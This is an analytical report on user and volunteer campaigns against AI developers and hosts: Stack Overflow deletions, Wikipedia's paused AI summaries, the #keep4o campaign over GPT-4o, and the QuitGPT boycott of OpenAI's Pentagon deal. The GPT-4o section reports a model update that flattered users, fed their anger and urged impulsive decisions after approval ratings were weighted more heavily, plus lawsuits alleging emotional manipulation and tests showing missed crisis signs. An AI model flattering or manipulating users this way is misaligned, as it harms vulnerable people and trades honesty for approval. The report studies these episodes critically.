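The protesters had given up the legal right to stop Stack Overflow from displaying their answers. Contributors keep the copyright in their posts but publish them under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY-SA. It lets anyone copy and adapt the text, "even commercially" in the words DevClass quotes, if they credit the author and share any adaptation on the same terms. An author cannot revoke the licence for people who follow those terms. An author might still argue that an AI company broke the licence by failing to give credit, but a court would have to decide that, and deleting the answer would not help the case.

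The other obstacle to withdrawing posts was that copies of them existed. The site keeps earlier versions of every post, so moderators could quickly undo the edits. Complete data dumps were already on the Internet Archive and on the computers of volunteers, who share them through BitTorrent, a system with no central server to shut down. After the 2023 dispute, contributors had urged one another to keep more of these copies so that the company could never cut off access to the archive. The copies also kept authors who later wanted to leave from removing their work from it.

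Finally, developers had trained models on the posts years before the deletions of May 2024. jlericson made the same point about the company's attempt to restrict the dump in March 2023. ChatGPT's knowledge then ended in September 2021, so the restriction came a year and a half too late to affect it. The deletions did not change existing models, and a developer training a new one could use an old copy of the posts. To deny developers anything, contributors would have had to stop writing new answers. Many did stop around this time, though mostly because programmers were taking their questions to chatbots.

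### Wikipedia's article summaries

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers and software, announced a two-week experiment in June 2025. A tenth of readers on the mobile site would be able to open a short summary at the top of some articles, written by an open AI model from the company Cohere. The summaries simplified the existing text and would carry a label marking them as unverified.

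Editors objected almost unanimously on the page where the Foundation had asked for comments. They argued that the summaries would contain errors and that readers would blame Wikipedia. Articles already open with a summary that volunteers write and can correct. An AI summary above it would be more prominent without having gone through the same checks. Several also thought it foolish to imitate Google's AI summaries when Wikipedia's advantage was that people had written it.

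The Foundation paused the launch within days. It acknowledged that it should have introduced the idea better and said it had no plans to bring summaries to Wikipedia without editors' involvement. The objections almost certainly caused the pause, since staff announced it in reply to them. The Foundation did not rule out other uses of AI, and it had said that spring that it wanted to use AI to help editors with tedious work.

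Editors later made their own rules. In August 2025 English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it showed clear signs that AI had written it and nobody had checked it, such as references to nonexistent works. This resembles the Stack Exchange settlement, except that Wikipedia's editors didn't need a company's agreement. They had reason to act. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI generated about 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles.

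### Why the outcomes differed

The strikers at Stack Exchange and the editors at Wikipedia did skilled work every day, and their hosts could not easily replace them. But the people who deleted their Stack Overflow answers in 2024 had already done their valuable work. Stack Overflow had the answers, a licence to use them and the means to restore them, so even ten years of excellent answers gave a contributor almost no extra leverage.

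The deleters were also poorly organized. They acted mostly as individuals, without elected representatives or an agreed list of demands, and the moderators who had led the strike a year earlier opposed them in order to protect the archive. Better organization might have won them a concession, perhaps a way to opt out of future data sales. It probably would not have ended the OpenAI deal, which brought in new income when the company badly needed it.

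How much the organization had to give up also mattered in the other two cases. The Wikimedia Foundation, which has no shareholders, lost only an experiment. Stack Exchange gave up a moderation rule that brought in no direct revenue. It later weakened the term on data dumps, the one that interfered with selling data to AI companies.

These concessions all came from the organizations that host the sites. No AI developer changed a model, disclosed anything new or made a safety commitment because of them. The volunteers gained some control over AI-generated content on their sites, but very little over how developers use the sites' content. Developers may even have benefited, since answers and articles that volunteers have cleared of AI-generated text make better training data. Stack Overflow sells access to its posts, and the Wikimedia Foundation sells high-volume access to Wikipedia to customers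 including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

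## The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The campaign to keep GPT-4o put pressure directly on an AI developer over the character of one of its models, whereas the volunteers at Stack Exchange and Wikipedia put pressure on the organizations that host their work. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Many users liked its warm, chatty manner. When OpenAI removed it in August 2025, they won it back within about a day, but they could not stop its retirement six months later.

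### The flattering update of April 2025

Users had already changed GPT-4o's character once, without meaning to. After an OpenAI update in late April 2025, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

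OpenAI trains its models on a score that combines several reward signals, including accuracy, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI hasn't published the weights it gives these signals, but invented numbers show how such an addition can change a model. Suppose a candid answer gets 7 from the main signal and 5 from user approval, while a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the candid answer wins by 6.6 to 5.8. If approval counts for two fifths, the flattering answer wins by 6.6 to 6.2. Users can therefore push a model toward flattery without asking for it, just by pressing thumbs-up a little more often when a chatbot agrees with them.

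The buttons were probably not the only cause. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The company then wrongly relied on user approval a second time. Before the release, a small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific pre-release test for flattery, and it followed the users' judgment. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it knew that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version.

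OpenAI says it monitored user feedback over that weekend, and its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, thanks everyone who spoke up. Users' complaints probably hastened the reversal, but the company also had its own reason to act, since its Model Spec already discouraged flattery. Afterwards it promised to treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, to test for flattery, and to explain the known limitations of even small updates. No organized campaign had asked for these safety and transparency commitments.

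Users had in effect given OpenAI contradictory instructions by rewarding flattery when they rated individual answers with the feedback buttons, then complaining publicly about the result. OpenAI concluded that it had put too much weight on short-term feedback.

### Removal and return

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. In the launch presentation, OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that there was no notice period. Old conversations reopened in a GPT-5 model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to make the product simpler, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

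Users complained at once, many of them during a question-and-answer session OpenAI held on Reddit. In a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, one user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit on 8 August that the company would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to support it. On 12 August OpenAI made GPT-4o a default option for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

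The protest almost certainly caused OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o. Altman announced the return in reply to people demanding it, and ASCII.jp reported that he admitted OpenAI had underestimated what people liked about the model. Other problems may have made the company more willing to give way. The system that chose between GPT-5's versions had broken on launch day, which made the new model seem much less capable, and Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, noted that customers were leaving. Restoring GPT-4o was also fairly easy, because OpenAI was still running it for software developers through its API.

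Only paying customers got GPT-4o back. Free users had complained too, but they had no subscription to cancel. Altman also promised to make it clearer which model was answering, according to a post reproduced by Willison (2025).

### Rerouting and retirement

On 2 September OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, even if the user had chosen a different one. Reasoning models take longer to work through a problem before answering. Later that month users noticed that models they hadn't chosen were answering them, and on 27 September Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), an independent researcher's study of the campaign, records both statements.

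The rerouting undid part of what the protesters had won in August. They could still select GPT-4o, but another model might answer when they were upset, which was when many of them valued it most. A new petition asked OpenAI to stop substituting other models. Turley defended the practice as a safety measure and OpenAI continued it, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a history of the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

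In November 2025, OpenAI still had not announced when it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February, giving users 15 days, which is hard to call plenty of notice. Under its current API policy, OpenAI promises software developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires less.

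OpenAI (2026) justified the retirement by saying that improvements to newer models were in place and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say how many people that was. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1 percent of those would be 700,000, though fewer people use it daily. Campaigners objected that free users could not choose GPT-4o at all, and that ChatGPT kept switching paying users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back manually. Both objections are fair. If, for example, one user in twenty paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o, which is still a small minority but not quite a negligible one.

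A petition to keep the model, started in April 2025, passed 20,000 signatures after the announcement. Users posted screenshots of cancelled subscriptions and filled the comments on one of Altman's live broadcasts, but OpenAI did not change the retirement date. Posting under the campaign's hashtag, #keep4o, peaked around the retirement, at a higher level than when the campaign had succeeded earlier.

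Afterwards the campaigners asked for less. On 28 February, more than thirty people held a vigil with several hundred paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group called on OpenAI to publish the model's weights, or at least to promise not to delete them. By October the main petition had 23,930 signatures, but a petition to release the weights for research had 472. OpenAI had answered none of these later demands, according to 量子位.

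The API only partly made up for the loss of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. In March 2025, OpenAI said it planned to release a fixed version of the updated GPT-4o that ChatGPT was then using, but it had not done so by August 2026. Four days after the retirement, it withdrew the API version that was updated to match the one in ChatGPT, leaving only older versions. OpenAI now plans to close the last of GPT-4o's fixed text versions on 14 January 2027. It gave three months' notice, half the minimum in its own policy for generally available models.

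### What OpenAI changed in later models

The campaign may have influenced built-in values most in GPT-4o's successors. In August 2025, Altman said OpenAI was working on a warmer personality for GPT-5 that would be less polarizing than GPT-4o's, VentureBeat reported. In its notice retiring GPT-4o, OpenAI said that feedback from people who had wanted the model back had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It listed improvements to their personality, better support for creative work, and settings that let users choose a friendly style or adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

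OpenAI had a motive to say this, because it was using those improvements to justify the retirement. The settings were also not entirely a response to the campaign, since OpenAI had already said in April 2025, after withdrawing the flattering update, that users would be able to choose among several default personalities. Protesters can more plausibly take credit for the change in tone, because GPT-5 launched without the warmth they wanted and OpenAI promised to add it within days of their complaints.

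Many campaigners were not satisfied. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), a reporter at Fortune, attributed the February revolt partly to the newer model's colder personality. The models that the feedback had shaped did not last long either. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* shows that the company removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after GPT-4o. Warmth settings can outlast any one model, but OpenAI still decides how far users can adjust them.

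### What the campaigners wanted

Two studies of #keep4o posts on X are the best evidence of the campaigners' reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts during the first protest, between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 27 percent of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both, and 59 percent matched none of the ten themes.

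The study then examined why private disappointment became public protest. A program searched the posts for language about losing a choice and for language about users' rights. Rights language appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 percent of those that did not. It appeared in 52 percent of the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed". Language of grief and betrayal showed no clear link with loss of choice.

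This suggests that removing the model without asking anyone gave people a grievance beyond missing it. But the result is a correlation between kinds of wording, and someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on them is already close to making a claim about rights. The correlation cannot show that a more gradual removal would have prevented the protest.

Wu followed the campaign for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, stated reasons and requests. Among the posts clear enough to classify, the most common theme, at 15 percent, was how OpenAI had responded and whether users could trust it, followed closely by users' experiences with GPT-4o.

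Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style and the quality of its answers, and 29 percent users' rights. Another 28 percent said that nothing else was an adequate replacement. The 27,560 posts that made a specific demand asked for a wide range of things:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
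| OpenAI should explain its decisions and take responsibility for them | 46% |
| Restore GPT-4o or keep it available | 42% |
| Stop rerouting or other changes to the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Give users more control over which model they use | 20% |
| Stop portraying users as addicted or delusional | 13% |
| Recognize the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| Give fair notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
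| Preserve the model or release it for independent use | 4% |

A post could make up to three demands, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. About 16,000 posts made only demands other than access, three times as many as asked for access alone. Much of the campaign was therefore about how OpenAI made and explained its decisions. The exact percentages are provisional. Wu has so far checked only how posts were sorted by reason. One person and five AI models classified a sample of 200 posts again, and agreement was moderate to good. Nobody has yet tested the sorting by demand in the same way.

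Neither study can show what most GPT-4o users wanted. People chose to post under a hashtag that was itself a demand, and those who preferred GPT-5 or didn't care had little reason to use it. A few very active campaigners can also write most of the posts in such a sample. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each.

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to cultural differences in how people see themselves in relation to others. That may be right, but the sample is small and over 90 percent of it came from X, so the gap could also reflect who uses X in each country. Naito's 38 percent for English posts is also well above the 27 percent in the larger August study, which used a different search and different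 definitions.

### The dispute over reliance

Campaigners argued that adults should be able to choose a tool they paid for, and that a company should not remove it suddenly after encouraging people to build their work and routines around it. Some autistic users had come to rely on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and organize what they wanted to say, according to a Forbes report cited by 量子位. Many resented the suggestion that they were ill or deluded.

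OpenAI had reason to worry about GPT-4o. A few days before launching GPT-5, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognize "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later that August, it listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Families began suing the company over ChatGPT that month, and seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt stronger than their attachment to earlier kinds of technology, and expressed unease about it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. One member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

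Some researchers think the campaign was evidence that people who become attached to a model may defend it against changes made for their own safety. Naito argues that a developer therefore has only a limited time to easily correct a model's behaviour before users become too attached to accept the correction.

OpenAI's conduct did not consistently match its warnings. It sold access to GPT-4o for six months after voicing these concerns, and its retirement announcement cited low usage and better replacements rather than harm. If OpenAI thought the model was dangerous, it should have said so in the announcement; otherwise, it had a weak case for giving users only two weeks' notice. Rerouting fits the safety argument better because it applied to the conversations where a mistake could do the most damage.

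Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested campaigners' claim that newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user faced problems such as grief, panic attacks or suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and a third OpenAI model each went through every conversation five times, and an AI system scored their 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

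| Average score | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy was not statistically significant, but the other two differences were. The gaps were much larger in some conversations than on average. When the user was a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis fell to 3.6 early in the conversation, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. When the user had panic attacks, GPT-4o gave safer advice, scoring 9.68 to GPT-5-mini's 7.64.

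Keeman and Keeman conclude that users were wrong about what had changed, but their evidence does not fully support this. They tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for most subscribers. Keeman's company makes the scoring system, and no human experts checked its scores. The AI judge gave all the models nearly 9 out of 10 for empathy, so it may have missed the differences in humour, rhythm and manner that users noticed. The results on crises are more useful, because they suggest that GPT-4o could seem caring and still overlook a person in danger. They do not show that the newer model was safer overall, since it was worse at avoiding unsafe advice.

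### When users want what a developer thinks harmful

A developer need not provide everything its users want, even if they are sincere and well organized. OpenAI was right to withdraw the flattering update, for example, even though people liked it in a short trial. Someone in a long conversation may also struggle to notice that the model is encouraging a delusion or has missed signs of a crisis. The case for refusing what users want is strongest in such conversations, because the harm may be severe and the user's satisfaction is a poor measure of it.

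However, users' attachment to a model is not enough reason to dismiss what they say about it. If a developer can treat every defence of a model as a symptom of dependence, no amount of user testimony could count in the model's favour. People also grow attached to things that are good for them. To find out whether the model was good for its users, researchers would need to follow them over time and compare how they fared with and without it, which none of these studies did.

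OpenAI could have given the campaigners much of what they wanted without keeping any harmful behaviour. It could have given several months' notice, explained its safety concerns and shown clearly whenever it switched models. Warmth can also be separated from the more dangerous faults, at least in principle. GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini scored about the same for empathy in Keeman and Keeman's test but differed in how well they recognized a crisis. This made OpenAI's warmth settings a sensible compromise, although they could not reproduce a particular model for people who felt they had lost a companion.

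Preserving the weights would have cost OpenAI little. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, and it kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users after retiring it in January 2026. Publishing the weights is a bigger step, because OpenAI could never recall them or add safeguards such as rerouting to other people's copies. The July coalition pointed out that OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a low risk in cybersecurity, biology and autonomous action, but those ratings don't cover emotional reliance, the harm at the centre of this dispute. Promising to keep the weights without publishing them would have avoided that risk and left OpenAI free to release the model later if better evidence showed it was safe.

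## The 2026 boycott of ChatGPT over the Pentagon contract

Two weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, it faced a boycott over its agreement to supply AI models to the US Department of Defense. The users boycotting ChatGPT could get much the same service elsewhere. Within three days OpenAI announced new contract wording against domestic surveillance. Its own staff had also been protesting, so it is unclear how much the boycott contributed to the change. ChatGPT has kept growing.

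### How QuitGPT began

QuitGPT, the campaign behind the boycott, started before the Pentagon agreement and first objected to a political donation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Donald Trump, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Campaigners also objected that the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, used GPT-4 to screen résumés.

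Futurism reported that the campaign claimed more than 700,000 supporters by mid-February. Its organizers say their first Instagram post received 20 million views, in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a non-profit that helps technology workers disclose wrongdoing. They follow the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's view that the best boycotts are narrow and easy to join. Scott Galloway, a marketing expert who had been urging people to give up many technology companies, later focused on ChatGPT alone.

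### Anthropic refuses and OpenAI agrees

The Pentagon gave QuitGPT a much bigger cause in the last week of February. Anthropic already supplied Claude for classified military work, under contracts that had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon now wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. It threatened to drop Anthropic, label the company a "supply chain risk", or use emergency production powers to force it to remove its safeguards.

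Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can now combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also considered current models too unreliable for weapons that choose their targets without a human.

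Talks collapsed the next day, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement. Earlier that day its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly backed Anthropic's stand, as Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reported.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) set out three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The parts of the contract it quoted allowed the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", but not for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The models also could not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. OpenAI argued that its safeguards were stronger than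 Anthropic's had been, because it would run the models on cloud servers with its own safety filters and involve security-cleared staff.

QuitGPT told supporters that OpenAI had agreed to killer robots and mass surveillance. Many people deleted the app that weekend. On Monday 2 March OpenAI published additional contract wording, and on Tuesday about three dozen people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters.

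### What the new wording restricts

The first of the two added sentences, which begins "Consistent with applicable laws", bars OpenAI's models from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. In the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

The reference to bought data was the most important change. The original clause covered only "private information". That would have left out location, browsing and financial records sold by data brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop*, a report on the renegotiation. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* suggests that such purchases were central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) reports that the Defense Intelligence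 Agency bought Americans' location data without warrants, and that Pentagon lawyers approved the practice.

Critics objected most to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". When an intelligence agency intercepts a foreigner's messages, it also collects messages from Americans who write to that person. The government treats this as incidental, even on a huge scale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argued that the new wording would still allow this collection. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" offers little more protection, because the government has long interpreted those laws as permitting such programs.

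The published wording also leaves "surveillance" undefined. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, doubted that the Pentagon would consider it surveillance to use a model to compile dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political fund that Anthropic helps to finance, so his view is not neutral. But Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, also thought that only publishing the full contract could settle what it meant.

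OpenAI said that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a new agreement to use its services. It did not publish the contract wording for this exclusion, and Carson doubted that such wording existed. Katrina Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, first promised a fuller explanation of the contract, then wrote that she was not obliged to share its language.

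The amendment did not address weapons. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called it "a significant improvement" on surveillance but noted this omission. OpenAI answered that fully autonomous weapons would have to run a model on the device itself, which a cloud-only contract does not allow. That is a good argument about drones that must work without a connection, but a weaker one about systems that can stay online.

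The amendment narrowed one gap and left several others. Outsiders cannot tell whether the amendment lasted. The parties had not formally signed the wording when OpenAI announced it, and later that week the company was reportedly seeking more safeguards. Neither side would give The Intercept the contract.

### How many people took part

QuitGPT's totals rose quickly, but they never counted only people who had stopped using ChatGPT. The 1.2 million figure comes from *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a forum post written just before Anthropic's deadline. The March figures come from Farrant (2026), *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*.

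| Date in 2026 | QuitGPT's total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Supporters of the boycott |
| Late February | 1.2 million | People who had joined the boycott |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | Cancellations, shared messages and sign-ups |
| Early March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges and shared messages |
| June | 4 million | Signatures, social media shares and app usage data |

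Someone who signed the pledge, shared a post and cancelled a subscription may have been counted three times. Even if the 2.5 million had all been different people who left for good, they would have been only about 0.3 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest* reported that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions. This was probably a misunderstanding, since Farrant gave the same number for every kind of action combined. The organizers later estimated that they had caused just over 200,000 cancellations, a figure Psst.org did not verify. At $20 a month, those cancellations would amount to $48 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue of $25 billion at the time. The organizers also claimed to have cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, but the company had no publicly traded shares whose price could confirm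 this.

In June, Everything-PR put the number of pledges to cancel at 700,000, which is more likely the February figure repeated than evidence of a collapse in support. A week earlier, Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* reported a claim of four million on the campaign's website. That total can't show that support had grown since March, because it included app usage data, and people stop using an app for many reasons.

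The most widely quoted figure came from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February from the day before. Almost four times as many people deleted the app as on Friday, but Lee did not give the actual numbers, so the figure does not show what share of its users ChatGPT lost. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged about three times their level in the previous month. The organizers gave a figure of almost 600 percent, about twice Sensor Tower's, without a source.

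Deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser. Lee also reported that ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13 percent that Saturday, but some of the missing users were probably taking the weekend off from work or study. A reported 17 percent fall in US website visits is also hard to interpret because it compares a Sunday with the previous Monday. Claude's visits rose 6 percent between the same two days, so its growth was probably real. ChatGPT's worldwide daily users rose 3 percent on the Monday after the boycott surged.

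### ChatGPT's growth after the boycott

OpenAI had not disclosed the number of cancellations by June, so outsiders could not tell how many of those who left in March came back. The later evidence covers ChatGPT's total audience and market share.

DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* shows that ChatGPT's market share, measured in web traffic by the analytics company Similarweb, fell from 87 to 65 percent during 2025, before the boycott started. Campaigners have still pointed to this fall as a sign of the boycott's success.

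Sensor Tower later reported that ChatGPT's share had dropped to 46.4 percent by the end of May 2026, from above 50 percent before January. Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude 10.3 percent. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), a Chinese report on the data, also gives monthly users: more than 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. These numbers are in nearly the same proportions as the shares, so Sensor Tower apparently added up each app's users, counting a person twice if they used two apps. On that method, ChatGPT's share can fall without anyone leaving it, because a ChatGPT user who also starts using Claude adds to the total.

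ChatGPT's position looks stronger by other measures. The research firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81 percent of all sessions across six chatbots in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Many people evidently have a second chatbot but open ChatGPT far more often. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by early November, 300 million more than in February. Some people surely left for good, but that growth was more than a hundred times QuitGPT's broadest count in March.

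### Why OpenAI changed the contract

The backlash as a whole almost certainly caused the amendment. Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the contract, and told employees that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The new sentences also addressed the weakness that critics had found. OpenAI presented them as a clarification, but if the original contract had already covered bought data, the company could have published that clause.

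It is much harder to say how much the boycott contributed to the amendment. By the Monday of the amendment, uninstalls and one-star reviews of ChatGPT had surged, and Claude had overtaken it at the top of Apple's US app chart. OpenAI's executives almost certainly knew all of this.

OpenAI also faced dissent from its own staff. Many signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and Townhall counted almost 500 signatories from OpenAI and Google together. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that the deal had not been worth it. Some staff wanted independent lawyers to review the whole contract. Another researcher, Noam Brown, later acknowledged that the original wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*.

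The staff seems to have mattered more than the subscribers. Altman addressed his explanation to employees before posting it publicly. In a leaked memo, Amodei claimed that OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms because it "cared about placating employees", and called its safeguards "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Amodei was not impartial, and he soon apologized for the memo's tone. Still, OpenAI would find it much harder to replace a group of senior researchers than a few hundred thousand subscribers.

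Journalists and lawyers supplied the detailed objections, such as those about the legal status of data brokers, which most boycotters were not discussing. Anthropic's refusal mattered too, because it showed that a developer could turn the Pentagon down. The Pentagon had just lost one supplier, so it also had a reason to be flexible with the next.

The boycotters therefore shared their demand for limits on surveillance with OpenAI's staff, outside lawyers and a competitor. Of these groups, only QuitGPT demanded an end to executives' political donations, and OpenAI did not meet that demand. The boycott probably made the backlash more visible and embarrassing, but there is no good evidence that it would have changed the contract by itself.

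### Why switching was cheap

Bregman told readers that they could switch from ChatGPT in ten seconds and lose almost nothing. That is optimistic for anyone with years of saved conversations, but he was broadly right. Several chatbots were about as good for everyday tasks and had free versions, and Claude had recently added a way to import a user's saved memories from another chatbot. Users could also switch without their friends, which is harder to do on a social network. Neither Reddit's protesters nor GPT-4o's admirers had such an easy alternative.

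QuitGPT recommended Claude and Gemini, as well as smaller services that it considered more private, such as Lumo and Confer. It warned people against Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. Someone could join the boycott within minutes of seeing a post about it, but they could return to ChatGPT just as easily, or use it alongside another chatbot.

Free users who quit withheld data and attention instead of money. Information for Practice's *Quit ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces part of Bregman's Guardian article, which urges free users to delete the app because their conversations "still feed the machine". Under the definitions used here, that is a data strike as well as a boycott. Anyone who then let Anthropic train on their chats also made a conscious data contribution. The money and publicity probably mattered far more to both companies than the few conversations lost or gained.

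Institutions cannot switch so quickly. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that the military would have to remove Claude from each system separately and put any replacement through security reviews. One expert it quotes says even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Businesses that have built a model into their software face a similar but milder problem.

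### How customers rewarded Anthropic

Many boycotters switched to Claude, whose developer's position they preferred. Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on 27 February and another 51 percent the next day, and on 2 March they exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter on each of the first two days, so some of the new users were paying.

Claude had already been rising in Apple's US chart, from 124th on 28 January to the top 20 for most of February, according to Digiday. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still about 60 times as large as Claude's, so even a small share of ChatGPT users switching could produce a very large increase in Claude's figures.

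Anthropic had already refused before these customers arrived, so they did not cause the refusal, but they made it less costly. They also gave other developers some evidence that a public limit on military use can attract business. That may be the boycott's most useful effect, though it is hard to measure.

The government could do a developer much more harm. On 5 March the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it had previously used only for foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave military contractors six months to stop using Anthropic's AI, and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would comply, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. A developer deciding whether to copy Anthropic would have to weigh the risk of similar punishment against the benefit of a few weeks at the top of the app charts.

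Anthropic's limits were also narrower than some of its new customers may have realized. The company supports most military uses of AI, and the armed forces were using Claude to help analyse data for strikes on Iran. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. QuitGPT also recommended Google's Gemini, but Google had its own military contract. The boycott could reward a company for refusing two particular uses, but it gave people no clear way to show that they wanted AI kept out of war altogether.

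### Consumers against government and business customers

OpenAI's 2025 contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). About 830,000 people would have to cancel $20-a-month subscriptions for a year to cost the company as much. That is roughly four times the number of cancellations QuitGPT claims to have caused. The Pentagon is also a single customer that can state exactly what it wants.

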